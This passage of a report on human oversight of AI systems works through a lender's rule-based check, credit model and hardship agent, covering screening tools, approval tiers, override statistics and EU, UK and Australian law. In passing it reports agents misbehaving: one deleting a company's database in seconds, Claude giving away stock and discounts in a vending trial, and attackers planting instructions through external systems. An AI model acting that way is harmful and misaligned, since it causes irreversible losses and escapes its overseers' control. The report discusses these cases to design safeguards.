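|---|---|---|
| Technical architecture | Is the way it works inherently opaque to the developer, the deployer, its users or the people it affects? Could its use of generative AI lead to harmful outputs? | B and C |
| Purpose | Does its output have a legal or significant effect on someone? Would any harm be hard to contest or put right? | A, B and C |
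| Context | Does it affect people with extra legal protection, such as children? Will it run in a public space? | C, if the law gives borrowers in hardship extra protection |
| Data | Does it use personal or confidential data? Is the data unrepresentative or likely to cause unwanted bias? | A, B and C |
| Level of autonomy | Does it operate autonomously? Does it make decisions without meaningful human oversight or validation? | A and C |
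| System design | Does it serve many purposes, or can people easily adapt it beyond its intended use? | C |

System A, the affordability check, and System B, the credit model, each get three yeses, but they need different oversight, which the total doesn't show. Because A is autonomous, the lender has to limit and audit the decisions that take effect without a person's involvement. B is opaque, so the lender has to find out whether its officers can recognise B's errors.

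The answers can change even if the software stays the same. The centre gives the example of a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when staff can monitor it. The risk grows if the chatbot runs day and night without oversight and takes on harder questions. It grows further if nobody responsible recognises the harm until long after a failure.

The National AI Centre's quicker tool, *AI screening questions* (2026), helps organisations spot high-risk proposals before anyone writes a business case. Two of its seven yes-or-no questions are about autonomy. They cover whether the system deals directly with users, with significant freedom and no meaningful oversight, and whether it acts autonomously at scale or would be hard to control. The other five cover personal or confidential information, people in vulnerable circumstances, regulated areas, harm that is hard to reverse,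 and adaptability. If any answer is yes, staff should consult senior leaders or a governance committee before they plan in detail.

The tool flags many systems. A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings gets a "yes" on the first question because it handles customers' names and phone numbers, although the centre uses it as an example of a system that needs less attention. The tool has no separate question about opacity. Systems that nobody can explain appear only as an example under adaptability, so an assessor might answer "no" to that question for B, which does a single job. Other questions would still flag B, but the committee might never discuss whether anyone can check its recommendations. The centre invites organisations to adjust the questions, and the lender should add one about opacity.

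### From risk factors to checkpoints

Screening identifies which systems need attention, but not what kind of attention they need. For agents, IMDA gives more detailed advice in version 1.5 of its framework, from May 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

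IMDA divides the risk factors into two groups. The impact of a failure depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, how many kinds of action it can take, and whether staff can reverse them. The likelihood of a failure depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, its exposure to external systems, and whether an outside company provides or operates it. External systems are in both groups because an agent can leak data to them or disrupt them, and attackers can use them to plant instructions.

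The framework covers opacity only where outside suppliers may limit what the deployer can see, probably because it focuses on agents built on generative AI models. Nobody can fully understand any of these models, so opacity would do little to distinguish between agents.

The framework doesn't assign weights to the factors. One sensible approach is to respond to the two groups of factors differently. If a factor makes errors worse, such as permission to write off debts, the lender needs a limit that works even when nobody notices the error. If a factor makes errors more likely, such as a loosely defined task, the lender can give narrower instructions or check more of the work. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces, and recommends extra monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

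It also recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users have asked to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain sum.

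If the lender applied this list literally to System C, its hardship agent, case workers would have to approve all 4,800 letters C sends a day. It would do better to make the letters reversible by holding each one for an hour before sending it. Case workers could then cancel a batch if they found a fault, without reading every letter.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. For a complicated plan, letting the person edit it may be more useful than offering only "approve" and "reject". For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification for either answer, so that approving is no easier than rejecting. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse the action by default.

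### How companies have set the limits

Dayos, the company whose IT support agent resets passwords without an engineer, used its ratings of severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review to define three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the employee who raised it. A reviewer audits a sample afterwards. |
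| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | Find the probable cause and propose a fix. An engineer must approve it. |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. |

The most unusual of these criteria is whether review is feasible. Dayos asks whether an approver could do the job before adding one, whereas many organisations would respond to a severe risk by adding an approver. Dayos keeps the agent out of the top tier altogether and says it will reconsider when safeguards improve.

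The weak point is that the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, and a request for access (tier 1) can look much like a change to permissions (tier 3). If the agent put 3 of 100 tier 3 tickets in tier 1, three security changes could go ahead without an engineer, and an audit might find them only after the damage. The company could prevent this by giving the agent a login that can't change security settings, whatever tier the agent chooses.

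Dayos, which sells the agent, supplied this account. The company reports that the switch from its old ticketing system took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but it gives no error rates or audit results. The case therefore illustrates a method but doesn't show how well it works.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sorts actions differently in its coding agent, CodeBuddy, which can read files without approval. It must ask before editing them, and the approval lasts for one session. It must also ask before running a shell command (a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer), but that approval can be permanent for the project or command. Users and organisations can loosen or tighten these defaults for each project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, and can ask again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved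 that type of command.

Tencent's categories are easier to enforce than Dayos's, because software can reliably tell reading from editing. But they are a rough guide to harm, since correcting a typo and changing a bank account number are both edits. Permissions that users can adjust also tend to become broader. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The lender should therefore sort C's actions by their consequences, as Dayos does, enforce those categories through the loan system, and not let individual case workers change them.

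The banking group OCBC adds a check in the middle of the work. Its AI agents draft memos on how private banking clients acquired their wealth. A person reviews the work after the agents have assessed the client's income and financial documents, and again at the end. The first review can catch a wrong figure before the rest of the memo depends on it. C needs a similar check early on to catch mistakes such as opening the account of someone else with the same name.

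### What override rates and response times reveal

Requiring approval protects people only if the approvers take it seriously. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

Neither measure is easy to interpret. Suppose officers change 30 of B's 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 3 per cent. If B made 30 errors and the officers caught them all, every final decision is right. If B made 100 errors and they caught 30, 70 wrong decisions remain. If B made 10 errors, and the officers caught one but also changed 29 correct recommendations, 38 decisions are wrong. The override rate is

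*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

where *p* is B's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that officers catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations they wrongly change. The lender knows the total but none of the three quantities that produce it.

The lender can estimate how many errors B made, and how many got through, if it also knows which of the officers' changes were justified and what share of errors they catch. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log every override with its reasons, which a manager can then check. The lender can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Suppose 24 of the 30 changes were justified, and officers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30 per cent. B then made about 80 errors (24 ÷ 0.3), and about 56 of them got through. With only 40 planted errors, the true total could easily be from about 50 to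 130, and it could be higher still if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones. It is difficult to judge whether changes to B's refusals were justified, because the lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Claude Code's 97 per cent approval rate is ambiguous in the same way, so Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command was more informative.

Differences between reviewers can be more informative than the average. IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ significantly from the norm. The comparison works best if the lender assigns applications to officers at random, because otherwise an officer who handles self-employed applicants may have good reason to disagree with B more often. Small differences mean little, because an officer who changes 3 per cent of recommendations on average will, by chance alone, change between 2 and 10 out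 of 200 in most periods.

Average response times are also hard to interpret, since a fast reviewer may be skilled. A minimum reading time is clearer. If nobody can read a repayment plan in less than 20 seconds, a case worker who approves one in 4 seconds has not read it. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated in law if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Officers who record a short reason, whether they agree or disagree, leave some evidence of that assessment.

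### Relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable

An organisation can adjust its oversight while a system is in use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe "graduated autonomy" in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda. An organisation starts with strict approval requirements and relaxes them as the agent demonstrates reliability. Requiring fewer approvals also reduces approval fatigue, which both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified as a core vulnerability.

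Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents in stages. From October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now starting to extend access to developers in other agencies, and contractors will follow. During the first stage, the agency built the logging and security controls that the second stage would need. The lender could likewise have case workers approve all of C's plans at first, then let C move payment dates without approval, and later let it make small cuts to instalments too.

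The weakness of this approach is that a good record on routine cases reveals little about rare ones. Suppose that in one hardship case in 500, the borrower has left a violent partner who still opens the post at her old address. A letter sent there could put her in danger. If the lender values the harm from such a mistake at $20,000 and the harm from a routine mistake at $20, then after 3,000 cases without a known error it can draw these conclusions:

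- For routine cases, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, so the expected harm is at most about $20 per 1,000 cases.
- C has handled only about six of the dangerous cases. Six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 39 per cent, because 0.61⁶ is about 5 per cent. With two such cases in every 1,000, the expected harm could be almost $16,000.

Nearly all of the possible harm would come from cases the record hardly covers. To be 95 per cent confident that C fails in fewer than 1 per cent of these dangerous cases, the lender would need to see it handle about 300 of them without a failure. That would take six weeks at 4,800 cases a day, but about 12 years for a small lender with 50 cases a day. The small lender could write test letters to fill part of the gap, but C may treat invented letters differently from real ones.

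C may also make more errors than the approval record shows. If case workers reject 5 of 3,000 plans but catch only 17 per cent of errors, C made about 29 errors and the case workers approved about 24 of them. An organisation should therefore base decisions to relax approvals on audits that use outside evidence, not on the approvals themselves.

The agent can also change after building up its record. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps information between sessions may drift from the version the organisation validated. They recommend monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes, such as refined prompts, and a full review when the organisation updates the model or adjusts the agent's autonomy. After an update to C's language model, the lender should restore some of the approvals until it has new evidence.

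Because people perform poorly when tired, the lender should not keep every approval forever, but it should relax them separately for each type of case. It also needs to keep checking a random sample after the approvals end, or it will stop collecting the evidence that justified ending them. The drug company MSD requires more than a good record. It sorts its agents into five levels, and before it enables the higher levels, it is installing software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

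### A full design for the lender

The table applies these methods to the lender's three systems.

| | A: affordability check | B: credit model | C: hardship agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews what, and when** | Two people approve each rule change. An officer checks borderline refusals before they go out. An auditor checks 100 others a month. | An officer decides every application, one in five without seeing B's score. | Case workers approve suspensions and large cuts in advance, and handle dangerous or disputed cases themselves. An auditor checks 40 other cases a day. |
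| **What the software blocks** | Refusals based on missing data | Scores for loans or applicants outside the range B has proved accurate for, and scores from an updated model that the lender hasn't tested | Suspensions without a sign-off, write-offs, changes to bank details, and access to other borrowers' accounts |
| **What it logs** | The data, the rule that led to the refusal, and the version of the rules | The data, score and model version, the officer's decision, reasons and time taken, and later repayments | Every step, the text behind each fact, every approval, and the model version |
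| **What triggers a stop** | An unusual refusal rate, or three successful appeals in a month against one rule | A model update, a sudden shift in scores, or too many defaults | An unusual number of cuts in an hour, or two audit errors of the same kind |

**System A** can go wrong because of a bad rule or bad data, and an officer can recognise both. Before a new rule takes effect, the lender runs it on last year's applications and checks which applicants it would newly refuse. This check would reveal a rule that turns away seasonal workers.

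Data errors matter most near the limit of 40 per cent. Suppose an applicant's repayments would be $1,620 a month and her monthly income is recorded as $4,000. The ratio is 40.5 per cent, so A refuses her. If a clerk mistyped her income and it is really $4,100, the correct ratio is 39.5 per cent and she should have passed. If A refuses 50 applications a day and 8 of them are within two percentage points of the limit, an officer can check those 8 against payslips in about an hour and a half, while the other 42 refusals go out at once.

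When a rule reaches its limit of three successful appeals, a named manager suspends it, and officers decide the applications it would have refused. They can leave the other rules running because they know which one caused the problem.

**System B** produces 200 recommendations a week, which take one officer 40 hours to review at 12 minutes each. She decides 40 of the applications without B's score. The lender plants about three errors a week among the rest and corrects them before any applicant receives a decision.

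Refusals need at least as much of a loan officer's time as approvals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. The loan officer could easily slip into the same habit, so the loan system prompts her for a short reason whether she approves or refuses.

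The most reliable sign of trouble with B is more defaults than it predicted, but this may take a year to show. If B's estimates imply 40 defaults among 1,000 loans, chance alone would produce more than 52 in only about one in 40 such groups, so the lender stops using B at 53. A recession could cause that many defaults even if B had been accurate before, but the lender should still stop using B because its estimates no longer hold. The lender also needs faster signals, such as a sudden rise in the share of applicants B would refuse. The contract requires the vendor to announce updates, and the lender withholds a new version's scores until it has tested them. While B is out of use, officers decide alone, as they already do for one application in five, though the lender may need a second officer to keep up.

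**System C.** C may move payment dates and cut instalments by up to a quarter for three months without approval. Suppose these changes cover 93 per cent of its 4,800 daily cases. Another 5 per cent involve a suspension or a larger cut, which a case worker must approve before C changes the account or writes to the borrower. C passes the remaining 2 per cent to a case worker and takes no further action. These include cases where the borrower disputes the debt or may be in danger.

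| Work | Cases a day | Time per case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve suspensions and larger cuts | 240 | 8 minutes | 4 |
| Handle dangerous and disputed cases | 96 | 30 minutes | 6 |
| Audit the rest | 40 | 12 minutes | 1 |

The lender needs 11 people, compared with about 100 clerks if people did all the work. Each of the four approvers gets 60 plans a day. She can read them all, but the work is tiring, so the lender plants errors among these plans too.

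The loan system enforces most of these limits. It compares the account number with the borrower's login before C can continue, so that C doesn't confuse customers with the same name. Software can't enforce the last category as firmly, because C has to recognise from a letter that a borrower may be in danger. A second AI system can look for the same signs, and every message should offer the borrower a person to talk to. Some cases will still be missed, so the auditor should deliberately select letters that mention a separation or a change of address.

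IMDA advises matching the response to the alert. If an account update fails three times, the case goes on a list for the next morning. If C tries to open another borrower's account, the system freezes that case. If C normally cuts 180 instalments an hour and the number rises above 225, C stops taking new cases, because such a jump would almost never happen by chance.

This last alarm catches only large faults. If C mistook parental leave for unemployment and this affected 3 per cent of borrowers, C would make at most 18 extra cuts an hour, which would never bring the total to the 225 that triggers the alarm. The auditor's 40 cases would include at least one of these borrowers on about 70 per cent of days, but the auditor would still have to recognise the mistake.

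The stop control has to be outside C, where C can't interfere with it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. A case worker could then restore the old instalment, cancel the letter in the queue and reopen the request in one step. Eleven people can't handle C's 600 cases an hour, so a simple written rule applies while C is off: each applicant's next payment is postponed by 14 days, and they are told that a person will reply.

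### If a written rule set C's instalments

Now suppose the lender makes C's choice of instalment less opaque by using a written rule to calculate every cut from the borrower's income, rent and debts. C still reads the letters, collects the facts, updates the accounts and writes back, with the same permissions and without needing approval.

Staff can now read the rule before it takes effect and test it on last year's borrowers. The auditor compares C's facts with the documents and redoes the sum, rather than judging whether each plan leaves the borrower enough to live on. This takes 3 minutes instead of 12, so she can audit 160 cases a day. The chance that her sample includes a borrower on parental leave rises from 70 to 99 per cent, and the mistake is easier to recognise because the wrong fact is on the page. Approvers of larger cuts also have less to work out.

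The blocks, the letter queue and the stop control stay as they were. C can still misread a letter or open the wrong account 600 times an hour. A wrong suspension does as much harm as before, so suspensions still need a sign-off.

The rule also can't account for circumstances that nobody wrote into it, such as a funeral the borrower has to pay for next month. The lender therefore also refers borrowers to a case worker if they reply that the plan doesn't fit their circumstances, and it counts those replies. If many of them mention the same thing, the lender should change the rule.

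## What do AI and data protection laws require?

The lender might choose to limit, log and review its systems anyway, but some countries require some of these measures by law. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems with certain uses, and requires human oversight suited to each of those systems. Data protection law has separate rules for decisions that software makes about people, and these depend mainly on whether a person took a real part in the decision. The lender may therefore avoid those rules by having a loan officer take a real part in each decision, but the AI Act would still apply.

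### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including jobs, education and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan, so System B, the lender's credit model, is high-risk. A learned model that staff could read, like Amsterdam's, would also be high-risk if a lender used it to score credit.

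A high-risk AI system is still classified as high-risk if an officer makes the final decision. In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, and because the high-risk rules themselves require human oversight. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Skadden expects them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

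A provider can claim an exemption for a system that plays a minor part in a listed use, for example by doing only preparatory work. According to Article 6, as published on ai-act-law.eu in *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, no exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. B profiles people, so its provider cannot claim an exemption.

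System A, the affordability check, probably falls outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would therefore place no duties on A, even though it refuses applicants and nobody checks most of the refusals. Robodebt's averaging would have fallen outside the Act for the same reason.

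System C, the hardship agent, is harder to classify. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. C's status may depend on whether working out what a borrower can afford counts as evaluating creditworthiness. If it doesn't, the lender has far fewer duties for C, its most autonomous system, than for B, which only advises. Borrowers would still have to be told they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

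When the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III, it must consider "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously" and whether a person can override a potentially harmful decision (Article 7(2), reproduced in *Article 7 amendments to Annex III*). The criteria don't mention opacity separately. The new use must also fall within one of Annex III's eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Changes to the list apply to everyone, so a regulator can't use this power to classify one company's agent as high-risk just because it runs without supervision.

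### What overseers must be able to do

Once a system is high-risk, its autonomy affects the oversight it needs. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official copy with the 2026 amendments, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider must also supply the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows how these apply to B.

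| What an overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows which applicants B has proved accurate for, and sees a warning if its scores shift. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She has seen examples of B's past mistakes that other officers accepted. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She reads an 8 per cent chance of default as about 8 defaults among 100 similar loans. |
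| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can lend when B recommends a refusal, and reopen an application. |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She or a manager can switch B off, and officers can decide without it. |

Article 14 doesn't list opacity among the factors that oversight must be commensurate with, but it addresses opacity by requiring that overseers be able to interpret the system's output. This requirement is modest, because a loan officer can understand what an 8 per cent chance of default means and still be unable to tell that the right figure was 20 per cent.

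The evidence on human reviewers would also justify a stronger duty on automation bias. Bad advice still influenced the Pakistani doctors after their training and the European recruiters and bankers after a warning, so awareness alone probably won't protect B's applicants. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a provider or deployer to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

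The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer recognises 60 per cent of false matches. One reviewer would approve 40 in every 100. If two reviewers made independent mistakes, both would approve only 16 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). In practice they compare the same two photographs, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other, so the real number would be higher. It could approach 40 if the second reviewer knew the first one's decision.

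National or EU legislators can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-reviewer requirement if they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm. The requirement might have given Detroit's police a second chance to notice their mistake before they arrested the wrong man, but European legislators could exempt a police force in the same position.

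### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the lender gives an officer twice as many applications as she can properly check, she probably lacks the necessary support, though the Act sets no minimum review time.

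The lender must also ensure that the data it feeds into B is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor B's operation, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the lender has reason to think that B presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use of B and inform the vendor and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Banks and similar firms can meet the monitoring duty by complying with financial governance rules.

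Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for B, because a borrower may take a year to default. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would lack the evidence to find out why B's assessments of a group of borrowers were wrong.

The lender could have further duties if it counts as C's provider. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. If C's work is high-risk, the lender would itself have to design the oversight, even though another company supplies the language model and knows far more about it.

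### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

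Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If B's vendor lawfully sells the first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design, and lenders can keep using it, until the design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining B on newer loans would count as a significant change. This exemption gives a vendor some reason to keep an old model rather than replace it with a more readable one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

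Companies that follow an official "harmonised standard" are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have now published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

The standard on human oversight is a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the edition from the German standards body DIN, groups oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time people have to react, cases where they cannot technically intervene in real time, testing for automation bias, and ways to keep the two reviewers of a biometric match independent. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026,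 so these requirements may change. If the clause on testing remains in the final version, it could bring the rules closer to what the experiments on reviewers suggest is necessary.

The Commission also planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The amendment also expressly requires guidelines on Article 26. In addition, the amendment softened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it.

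### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers any technology that processes personal data. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ..." if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a general prohibition. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

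Article 22 clearly covers A's automatic refusals, although A is too simple to fall under the AI Act. Refusals in borderline cases are exempt because an officer checks them. The monthly audit doesn't exempt any others, because it happens after the decision.

B is harder to classify because an officer always decides. The Court considered a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay, and sold them to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

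The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that had the information would not have to provide one.

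The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a low override rate doesn't prove that officers rely strongly on B's score, because they may agree with it for good reasons. The lender could learn more by randomly assigning some applications to officers who don't see the score. Suppose these officers refuse 60 of every 100 applicants whom B would have refused, while officers who see the score refuse 97. Seeing the score would then account for about 37 more refusals per 100 such applicants, which would be good evidence of strong reliance even though an officer had signed every decision.

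Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer could formally meet both conditions and still follow B whenever she was unsure. The *SCHUFA* ruling therefore makes it riskier for the lender to rely on her presence alone.

### What the organisation has to explain

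A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025) the Court ruled on what this means.

The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. The agency doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and disclosing a complex formula would not be enough. Publishing B's 800 decision trees would therefore not meet the requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

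The lender can provide such an explanation without being able to read B, by rerunning the application with one fact changed. It could tell the applicant with a low income and a recent house move that a higher income would have cut her estimated risk from 15 to 5 per cent. The feature attribution would not have shown this. A rerun could also expose a bad rule, for example if changing the loan broker's name turned a refusal into an approval. But it wouldn't show whether B was right to give income so much weight.

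The words "actually applied" create a problem for C, because a language model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced its answer. The lender therefore shouldn't simply forward those reasons as the explanation. If a written rule sets the instalment, staff can show the borrower the calculation.

A company can't refuse an explanation merely by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. This could help applicants overcome B's secrecy, though not its complexity.

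Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III. The deployer must tell the affected person what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right applies even if an official or loan officer genuinely made the decision.

### The UK and Australia

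The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

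The ICO's guidance applies this test to each decision, based on what the reviewer does. In its hiring example, a manager weighs up one candidate but rejects another with a click, and is meaningfully involved only in the first decision. B could also produce both kinds of decision, if an officer phones one applicant's employer but clicks through the next refusal. The logs of overrides and reasons that the ICO recommends would help the lender tell the two kinds apart.

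The UK test is whether the person's involvement was meaningful, while the test in *SCHUFA* is how much the decision relied on the score. The two tests may lead to different results for an officer who spends 12 minutes on a file, can't judge B's estimate and follows it. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it. The requirement to consider profiling could lead them to a similar result.

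Australia's new rule is broader but requires less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies to decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The policy must list the kinds of personal information used and distinguish decisions that programs make alone from those they help a person to make.

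The new duty would cover A, B and C, whether or not they counted as AI and whether or not an officer took part. It would also cover a scheme like Robodebt. But a general statement in a privacy policy wouldn't have told a welfare recipient how the government had calculated her debt. The duty also gives people no right to an individual explanation or a human review, and Australia's guidance on overseeing AI is voluntary.

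### Where autonomy and opacity change the legal duties

| Rule | Effect of autonomy | Effect of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, whether a listed use is high-risk | None. A human reviewer doesn't change the classification. | None |
| AI Act, adding uses to the list | The Commission must consider it. | Not a separate criterion |
| AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems | Measures must match the level of autonomy. | Overseers must be able to interpret the output. |
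| GDPR, automated decisions | The rule applies if nobody takes a real part, or if the decision relies strongly on a score. | The organisation must explain the result, however complex the system. |
| UK, automated decisions | Safeguards apply without meaningful human involvement. | People are entitled to information about the decision. |
| Australia, privacy policies | The policy must say which decisions programs make alone. | None |

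The laws address autonomy mostly by adding safeguards when people do less, and opacity mostly by requiring explanations. The Commission, however, gives opacity as a main reason for having the AI Act, because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision. Rudin recommends choosing a readable model where one would work as well, but no rule in the table requires a lender to do so. The rules also don't expressly require extra checks when reviewers can't recognise a system's errors.

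### Can an AI agent comply with Article 14?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each organisation's role is clear. But an agent can take on new tools and tasks, and its behaviour may depend on a model from one company, software from another and permissions set by a third. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, similarly describe a "human oversight paradox", in which the law requires human control of systems built to be autonomous.

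Gardhouse and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A vending machine is not a high-risk use, but the example shows why the power to override an output may not be enough. The losses came from many small decisions, and a supervisor who looked at one discount might have found it reasonable.

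The wording of Article 14 leaves more room for agents than this criticism suggests. It requires oversight to match the system's autonomy, and overseers to be able to monitor the system and stop it safely, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The lender's design for C could plausibly qualify, since it has alarms, audits, a stop control outside the agent, and approvals for suspensions. The draft standard also allows intervention triggered by alerts, and has a clause for cases where real-time intervention is infeasible. The Act's definition of AI mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and the possibility that a system will adapt after deployment, so its drafters did not assume that every system would stay the same.

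Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee a system "effectively" while it is in use. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it, and a review the next day would not have been effective oversight of that deletion. Actions this fast have to be limited in advance, for example by narrow permissions or a delay before deletion. Article 14 allows providers to build measures into the system, but it is uncertain whether a regulator would accept a permission limit as human oversight when no person is watching.

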